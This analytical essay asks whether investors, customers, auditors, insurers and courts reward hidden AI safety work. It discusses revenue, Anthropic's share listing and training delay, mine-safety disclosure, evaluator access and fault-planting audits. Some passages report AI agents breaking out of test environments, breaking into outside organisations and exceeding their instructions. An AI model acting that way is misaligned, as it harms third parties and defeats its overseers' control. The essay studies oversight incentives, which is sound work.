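The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If both figures are right, monthly sales rose from about $3.3 billion to about $5.8 billion in a few weeks, and customers can't have left in large numbers over the Hugging Face breach.

However, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two reports, and a popular new model could hide a substantial loss of customers. If customers worth 5% of August's revenue had left because of the breach, OpenAI would have lost $2 billion a year. Its revenue would still have risen by about $30 billion, instead of perhaps $32 billion without the breach. The figures are also uncertain because "above $40 billion" is only a minimum, each figure may describe an earlier month than the one in which it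 appeared, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the later one.

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, so they are more reliable. Two of the three months in its slow third quarter came after it disclosed the break-ins. That timing fits the prediction that customers punish failure, but the price cuts and the complaints about Claude Opus could explain the slow quarter equally well.

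Anthropic's count of large customers is slow to reflect cancellations. It includes every customer that spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026). A company that spent $150,000 between January and July and then cancelled in August because of the break-ins would still be in the September count, and could remain in the count until the following summer.

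Cancellation rates from before and after July would be much better evidence, as would departing customers' stated reasons. Customers who can switch within a day, such as those on the OpenRouter marketplace, could also provide evidence. From 21 to 30 July, OpenAI was the only one of the four developers that had publicly admitted a break-in, so a shift of traffic away from it in those nine days could be a reaction to the break-in. However, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at about the same time, and some customers would have switched to it anyway.

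Customers probably did not react strongly. The break-ins happened during tests and harmed outsiders, so most customers probably noticed no change in their own systems. By the middle of September, a customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over its break-in could not find a safer record at Anthropic or Meta, and Google disclosed a similar failure within days. Even customers who care a great deal about safety have little reason to switch when every leading developer has had a similar failure.

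### Anthropic's listing

Investors were able to consider the break-ins before Anthropic's share sale in November. The first risk listed in its prospectus was that models might behave in unintended ways. Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares at $83, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and the total rose to $93.5 billion when the banks used their option to sell more shares.

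Technology and chip companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, invested another $26 billion privately. Individual investors also took part, and Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for them, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

The sale shows that a developer can admit to three break-ins in July and still raise a record sum in November. Anthropic and its bankers proposed the price range after all of this news was public, so the range would already have reflected any value the company lost because of the break-ins. The final price was above the range, which shows only that demand was stronger than the sellers had expected, not that investors ignored the incidents. Investors also valued Anthropic at a lower multiple of its revenue in November than in May. The incidents, slower growth and falling AI prices may all have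 contributed to that.

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed just above $97. Major US indexes fell to seven-month lows that day. The shares then became very volatile.

| 2026 | Price of an Anthropic share |
|---|---:|
| 18 November, price in the offering | $83.00 |
| 19 November, opening price | $111.50 |
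| 19 November, close | about $97 |
| 24 November | about $78 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, opening price | $96.62 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |

The price of $78 is from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026). The shares lost about a fifth of their value in three trading days and regained most of it by the end of the week. *Prediction* (2026), a later article on the same site, attributes the fall to general pressure on AI shares from worries about spending on computing and an alleged spy plot against Nvidia. Neither worry concerned how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

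### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so the delay could push back everything that follows. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security.

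The shares rose by 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This rise suggests that investors did not punish caution.

Part of the rise probably came before the news. AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reported that the shares were already up 3.8% in German trading at about 12:20 local time, or 3:20 a.m. in San Francisco. They opened in New York 5.2% above Friday's close, almost two hours before EconoTimes published *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). If Amodei's essay came out after New York opened, the shares rose by at most about 10% after it.

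MarketBeat lists other reasons for the rise, including the rebound in AI shares and Anthropic's expected inclusion in stock indexes, which would require some funds to buy its shares. It classes the news of the delay as neutral because the later release may disappoint investors, but better safeguards may reassure them. Twelve analysts recommended buying the shares and one recommended holding them, although the ratings for which MarketBeat gives dates came out before the announcement.

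A formal event study wouldn't settle the matter, because estimating how a share normally moves with the market usually takes many months of prices, and Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days.

The penalty that we should look for is also quite small. Suppose the delay simply moves all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors want a return of 12% a year. The company's value would then fall by

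$$1 - \frac{1}{1.12^{6/52}} \approx 1.3\%$$

The loss would be larger if a competitor used those six weeks to win customers permanently. But a loss of 1.3%, or even 3%, would be impossible to spot in a share price that had just fallen by a fifth and recovered. The 30 November rise is decent evidence that investors were not horrified by the delay, but it can't show that they approved of it or that it cost Anthropic nothing.

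### Event studies of AI incidents

Researchers have measured the reaction to AI incidents at other companies, with mixed results. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21.04% at five American firms, but an average of five can depend heavily on one company. If four had lost 3% and the fifth 93%, the average would also be 21%. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms, though some of that risk may have existed before the incidents. The rest of the financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days.

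Research on cyber incidents uses a larger sample and finds a smaller effect. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* covers incidents from 2012 to 2022. It adjusts for share prices swinging more than usual around such events and for companies' shares tending to rise and fall together, because a researcher who ignores these patterns can easily mistake ordinary noise for a reaction. The study found no significant abnormal return across all incidents combined, but data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or about $1.9 billion, and incidents in the health sector cost 5.2%.

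A company that loses customer records can face fines, lawsuits and lost business. A break-in at another company might also lead to a lawsuit, but it may not harm the developer's own customers. The larger losses after data breaches therefore fit the idea that investors punish failures when they expect the company to bear the cost.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings to investors that the listed companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies reported fewer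 than 2% of the incidents.

Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, studied how share prices react to AI incidents. They found a weaker reaction where the company had disclosed the risk beforehand, as Allmendinger and colleagues report. One explanation is that the disclosure had already lowered the price. If an incident costs a company L and investors thought it had a probability q of happening, the price falls by only

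$$(1-q)L$$

when it does happen, because investors had already subtracted qL. With an expected loss of $10 billion and a probability of 30%, the price would fall by $7 billion on the day. The shareholders would still have lost $10 billion in total, so a weaker reaction on the day does not have to mean a lighter punishment.

This explanation works poorly for rare accidents. If a warning in a filing raised investors' estimate of the probability of an accident from 1% to 2%, the fall on the day of the accident would shrink only from $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion. That makes other explanations more likely. Shareholders would find it harder to sue over a risk the company had disclosed, and companies that describe their risks may be better prepared for them.

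Whatever the reason, the result suggests that Anthropic's 88 risk factors could soften investors' reaction to its next incident. Publishing warnings costs far less than four months of testing, and if similar warnings can give a careless developer some of the same protection, its share price gives it less reason to test.

Event studies also work poorly for the companies that matter most here. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents in the comparison by Allmendinger and colleagues, and a single incident has a tiny effect on the value of companies that large. Suppose an incident costs a $4 trillion company $5 billion, or 0.125% of its value, and the company's shares typically move 1.5% a day for other reasons. A researcher would need about 550 similar incidents to distinguish the average effect from chance. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed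 company except Alphabet, but it had no public share price to study.

### Developers that paused anyway

The pauses show that developers judged by scores and growth sometimes put safety ahead of them. OpenAI shelved a model that it had planned to release the following month. Eleven days after its shares started trading, Anthropic delayed its next model, although Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

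OpenAI's pauses came after incidents, however, so at least some of the failures were no longer hidden. A company whose agents break into other organisations has to worry about lawsuits and regulators, and it may be unable to use its own models safely until it fixes the problem. Customers could also notice GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Shelving the model may have protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public. We can learn fairly little from these decisions about work on failures that have not yet appeared.

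The August pause may not have hurt OpenAI much, either. The company resumed its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have released the model earlier without the pause.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because no incident forced it, though some of the work benefits the company directly. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was making its models' weights harder to steal. A competitor with stolen weights could offer the same model without paying to train it, so Anthropic would have a reason to protect them even if it cared only about profit. The alignment work (making the model behave in line with human values and intentions) better fits the description of hidden safety work.

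Anthropic was also unusually free to choose, because the offering had just brought it about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and its founders controlled the vote. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." A developer with little cash and impatient owners might not be able to keep such a promise, so Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of what others would do.

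The six-week delay is small compared with the speed-up from AI. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual loss would be smaller because the delay applies only to pretraining.

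Customers have not yet had a chance to punish Anthropic for the delay, because it will affect them only when the finished model arrives late. If a competitor takes the lead in the meantime, Anthropic's revenue in 2027 will be a better measure of the delay's commercial effect than its share price on 30 November. That effect may grow, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on safety was still unsatisfactory in January.

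## Whether outsiders can be made to see and reward hidden safety work

Customers can judge Anthropic's delayed model when it comes out, but they can't tell how much safer the extra weeks made it. Investors in American mining companies used to have a milder version of this problem. The government published safety records for every mine, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. In 2010 Congress made mining companies repeat the records in their financial reports, and injuries fell.

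### Mine safety in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The section requires mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to list serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. If a government inspector finds an imminent danger, an American company must also file a separate notice within four business days.

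Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared injuries at 2,168 mines whose owners had to report with injuries at 8,321 mines whose owners did not. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{reporting}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{other}}$$

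If injuries fell by 0.5 per 100 workers at reporting mines and by 0.3 at the others (invented figures), the rule's estimated effect would be a fall of 0.2. Better equipment or a new law for all mines would have reduced injuries in both groups, so the subtraction removes its effect.

In the real data, from 2002 to 2013, serious injuries at reporting mines fell by about 13% relative to other mines, and safety citations fell by about 11%. An injury counted as serious if it killed someone, permanently disabled them, or kept them off work for at least a week. Reporting mines averaged about 1.45 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so a company with 1,000 miners would have had about two fewer serious injuries a year. These percentages come from the working paper. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen,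 Floyd and colleagues, 2017), also found fewer injuries and citations.

The extra safety lowered productivity. Coal produced per hour of work fell by 7.1% at reporting mines, relative to the others. On the working paper's assumptions, labour costs were about 12.5% of revenue, so the lost productivity cost about 0.9% of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* mistakenly gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity. In the two-task model, k is positive for coal mining, because hours spent on safety can't be spent producing coal.

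Christensen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Reporting companies, many of which are well known, might have improved anyway because of public anger after the disaster. But the 2006 Sago mine disaster also caused an outcry and led to a new law for all mines, and both groups of mines responded alike. Inspectors might have gone easier on companies whose serious citations would reach investors, for example by recording serious violations as minor ones. Minor citations should then have risen or stayed level, but they fell too. Reporting companies also didn't sell their most dangerous mines to private owners more often than before. This is strong evidence that publicity can improve safety, at least where the government has already measured it.

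### Why it helped to repeat public information

The federal mine-safety agency had posted records of inspections and injuries on its website since 2000. But its database listed each mine separately, often under a subsidiary's name, and the average reporting company owned about 24 mines. An investor would have had to work out who owned each mine and then add up the records. The financial reports combined each company's records, and also reached people who weren't looking for safety information. Senior managers had to certify the reports every quarter, so they could no longer easily claim ignorance.

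Christensen and colleagues found no clear effect on the owner's shares when a danger order appeared only on the agency's website. Once companies also had to announce such orders to investors, the shares fell by an average of 0.70% over five trading days, although the evidence was fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level). Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment, so some investors probably cared about more than the fines. Managers may also have been ashamed of a bad record, and the study can't separate shame from fear of a lower share price.

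The rule depended on extensive government inspection. Inspectors have to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and they apply the same law everywhere. Congress only had to publicise the results. Nobody inspects frontier developers in this way, so a similar rule for AI would publicise much less.

### What AI companies tell investors

Publicly traded AI companies already have to warn investors about their main risks. To compare these warnings with AI incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and sorted both into 24 types of risk. Two versions of Claude did most of the sorting, and the main one agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

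The filings covered most system failures but hardly any harms to society. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and no filing before or after mentioned that type of risk.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. The companies had warned in advance about only 1% of harms to society, compared with 29% in the shuffled data, so they were leaving out these harms in particular.

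Disclosure has improved, but very unevenly. Companies left out 61% of system failures in 2016–2019 but only 19% in 2024–2026. They left out 99% of harms to society before 2024 and have left out 96% since. These figures probably understate how much companies left out, because even a general sentence about the right type of risk counted as disclosure.

### Risks that matter to a reasonable investor

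The law explains much of this gap. A company has to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares, a standard called financial materiality. Under a broader standard, impact materiality, a company would also disclose the risks it poses to people, even if they never cost the company anything. Requiring both is called double materiality.

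Suppose a company worth $1 trillion does $2 billion of damage to newspapers, but nobody can sue and the company expects to pay only $10 million in fines. An investor with $10,000 of its shares would lose 10 cents. No reasonable investor would care, so the company wouldn't have to disclose the risk. A smaller company might have to disclose the same harm, because the fine would take a larger share of its value.

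A prospectus can include the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy an AI developer, since that would certainly matter to investors, but financial materiality affects how the company describes the risk. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic listed the dangers of models that outpace its safeguards as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook's analyst Rolfes likewise describes the danger of AI agents going wrong in terms of lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs and lost trust among business customers. Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

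A longer prospectus wouldn't necessarily help outsiders see a company's safety work. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of companies' risk warnings when they went public. Anthropic's came to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400. Length may reflect the caution of a company's lawyers more than the danger of its products.

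Companies can also copy warnings easily. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that warnings about cyber risks were once linked with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies made these warnings regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened. AI warnings may be becoming less informative in the same way, since the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

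Congress avoided this problem with mines by requiring companies to report specific facts, even those too small to matter to an investor. It could also require AI developers to report every time an agent breaks out of a test environment. But Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing its own test runs, and a developer that reviewed none could truthfully have reported zero. A rule like this would reward developers for not checking unless someone else reviewed their test runs.

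### What an audit could measure

Injuries that make miners miss a week's work are easy to count, and a large mining company has enough of them each year to reveal a trend. But latent safety failures have not hurt anyone yet. If one developer had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another had a 2% chance, it would take more than 2,000 years of records from each to tell them apart by counting catastrophes.

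An audit would therefore have to measure the search for failures. Auditors could check how long testers had with a model, whether they ran the tests they had planned, and how many known weaknesses remained at release. They could also run a drill to see how quickly a developer can shut down every copy of a model. These measures would separate developer A, with its four months of tests, from developer B. But B could improve its result by keeping a model in testing for four months while doing very little actual testing.

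Planting faults would be harder to game. An auditor could secretly train m faults into a copy of the model and ask the developer's testers to search it. If they find f of the planted faults and r real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

$$\hat{N} = r \times \frac{m}{f}$$

If A's testers found 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, the estimate would be about 40 real faults in total, with about ten still hidden. If B's testers found only 5 of the 20, that would show their search was poor, even if they reported few real faults. The estimate assumes real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, so it would be too low if the worst real fault were one that neither the auditor nor the testers had imagined.

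Auditors can change companies' behaviour by publishing specific findings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Like mine injuries, and unlike a hidden route to a biological weapon, those errors were frequent enough to measure directly.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Six American technology companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House accord in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary. Regulators, insurers and large customers could all act on an audit's findings. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, and a customer would learn little from a simple pass, since A and B could both pass.

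### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Unlike mine inspectors, most outside testers of AI models can't insist on access, because the developer decides whether to let them in and for how long. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days with a new model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, so they couldn't run large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, said testers have to stay on developers' "good side" because access is voluntary.

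Developers can distort the public record by choosing which testers to invite back, even if every tester is honest and softens no findings. If developers favor the testers who cause the least trouble, most published evaluations will come from those testers.

Difficult tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million. If the developer pays, the evaluator becomes more dependent on the developer.

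Amodei proposed in September that developers bring evaluators inside their companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, published around the same time, reports only a promise from OpenAI.

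Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, UA.News reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

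Employee-level access should solve the problems of short tests and shared connections, but evaluators may still be limited in what they can tell everyone else. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this material could help other AI developers move faster.

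For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. That is much broader than the examples CNA had given in October, which were customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

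Anthropic's reason for removing material is fair, because publishing a faster way to build AI could intensify the race. But the same rule could hide evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Letting a second evaluator see the removed material would help.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or roughly 880 for each METR evaluator. Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only publish criticism or leave.

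### Insurance against a catastrophe

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to find out how careful a developer is. Suppose developers A and B each want $20 billion of cover. A has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs at least that much, and B has a 2% chance. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, A's premium should be $200 million a year and B's $400 million, so A would save $200 million a year by being more careful.

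If the insurer can't tell the two developers apart, it might charge each $300 million. A would pay too much and might drop its cover, while B would pay too little. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, insurers can counter this by monitoring their customers, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing cover to those who don't follow safety rules. Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on how well insurers do this.

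Insurers also have a poor record in some markets, where they have set premiums too low to win customers and encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. The article therefore proposes a legal requirement for frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, which would give it a reason to insist on strict inspections. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, since it would only be paying itself. The author works in AI insurance and so has an interest in the idea, but the proposal does address the main weakness of ordinary insurance for rare disasters, which is that insurers have few past accidents to base prices on.

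The existing insurance market is far from this. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported that insurers had refused the two companies comprehensive cover for AI risks. OpenAI had only about $300 million in cover for these risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

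Insurers are also withdrawing coverage for AI risks at other companies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A blanket exclusion treats the customers of A and B alike, so it gives neither developer a reason to test more. Cyber insurance went through a similar stage before insurers began selling specialised policies, so AI insurance may improve too.

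### Lawsuits and fines

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, which can also make that harm material to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues point to cases where legal pressure seems to have changed a company's behavior. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023.

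Fines can work even when no single victim has a good case. For banned uses of AI, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. Anthropic earned $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so 7% would be about $2.5 billion. Investors would notice a serious chance of losing that much. But this maximum applies only to banned uses, and a model with an undiscovered flaw may break no rule.

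Courts also act mostly after somebody has been hurt, and the threat of a very large judgment is weaker when a developer doesn't have the assets to pay it. If internal tests could become evidence against a developer, its lawyers might discourage staff from looking for problems or writing them down. A law could reduce the incentive to avoid looking by treating a thorough search as a partial defence if the developer fixed what it found. The court would need a reliable record of the search, which an independent auditor could supply.

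### Whether anyone pays for a good safety record

The strongest evidence that outsiders reward hidden safety work would be a developer getting a lower interest rate, cheaper insurance or a larger contract because of an audit or safety rating. The closest examples don't show this. Insurers have changed their terms, but for generative AI in general. Anthropic had the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, a C+, and Bloomberg Law reports that investors ordered about six times as many of its shares as were available, but they had many other reasons to want the shares, including the company's revenue growth.

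The mutual funds that sold mining shares are a better example, because they reacted to a specific safety finding. An AI developer's lender or insurer could do the same with a contract clause that raises the interest rate or premium if an evaluator reports a serious unfixed weakness. Such clauses may already exist in private contracts, but a clause that other developers don't know about gives them no reason to improve. The two sides would also first have to agree on what counts as a serious weakness, and the evaluator would need permission to report it to the lender or insurer.
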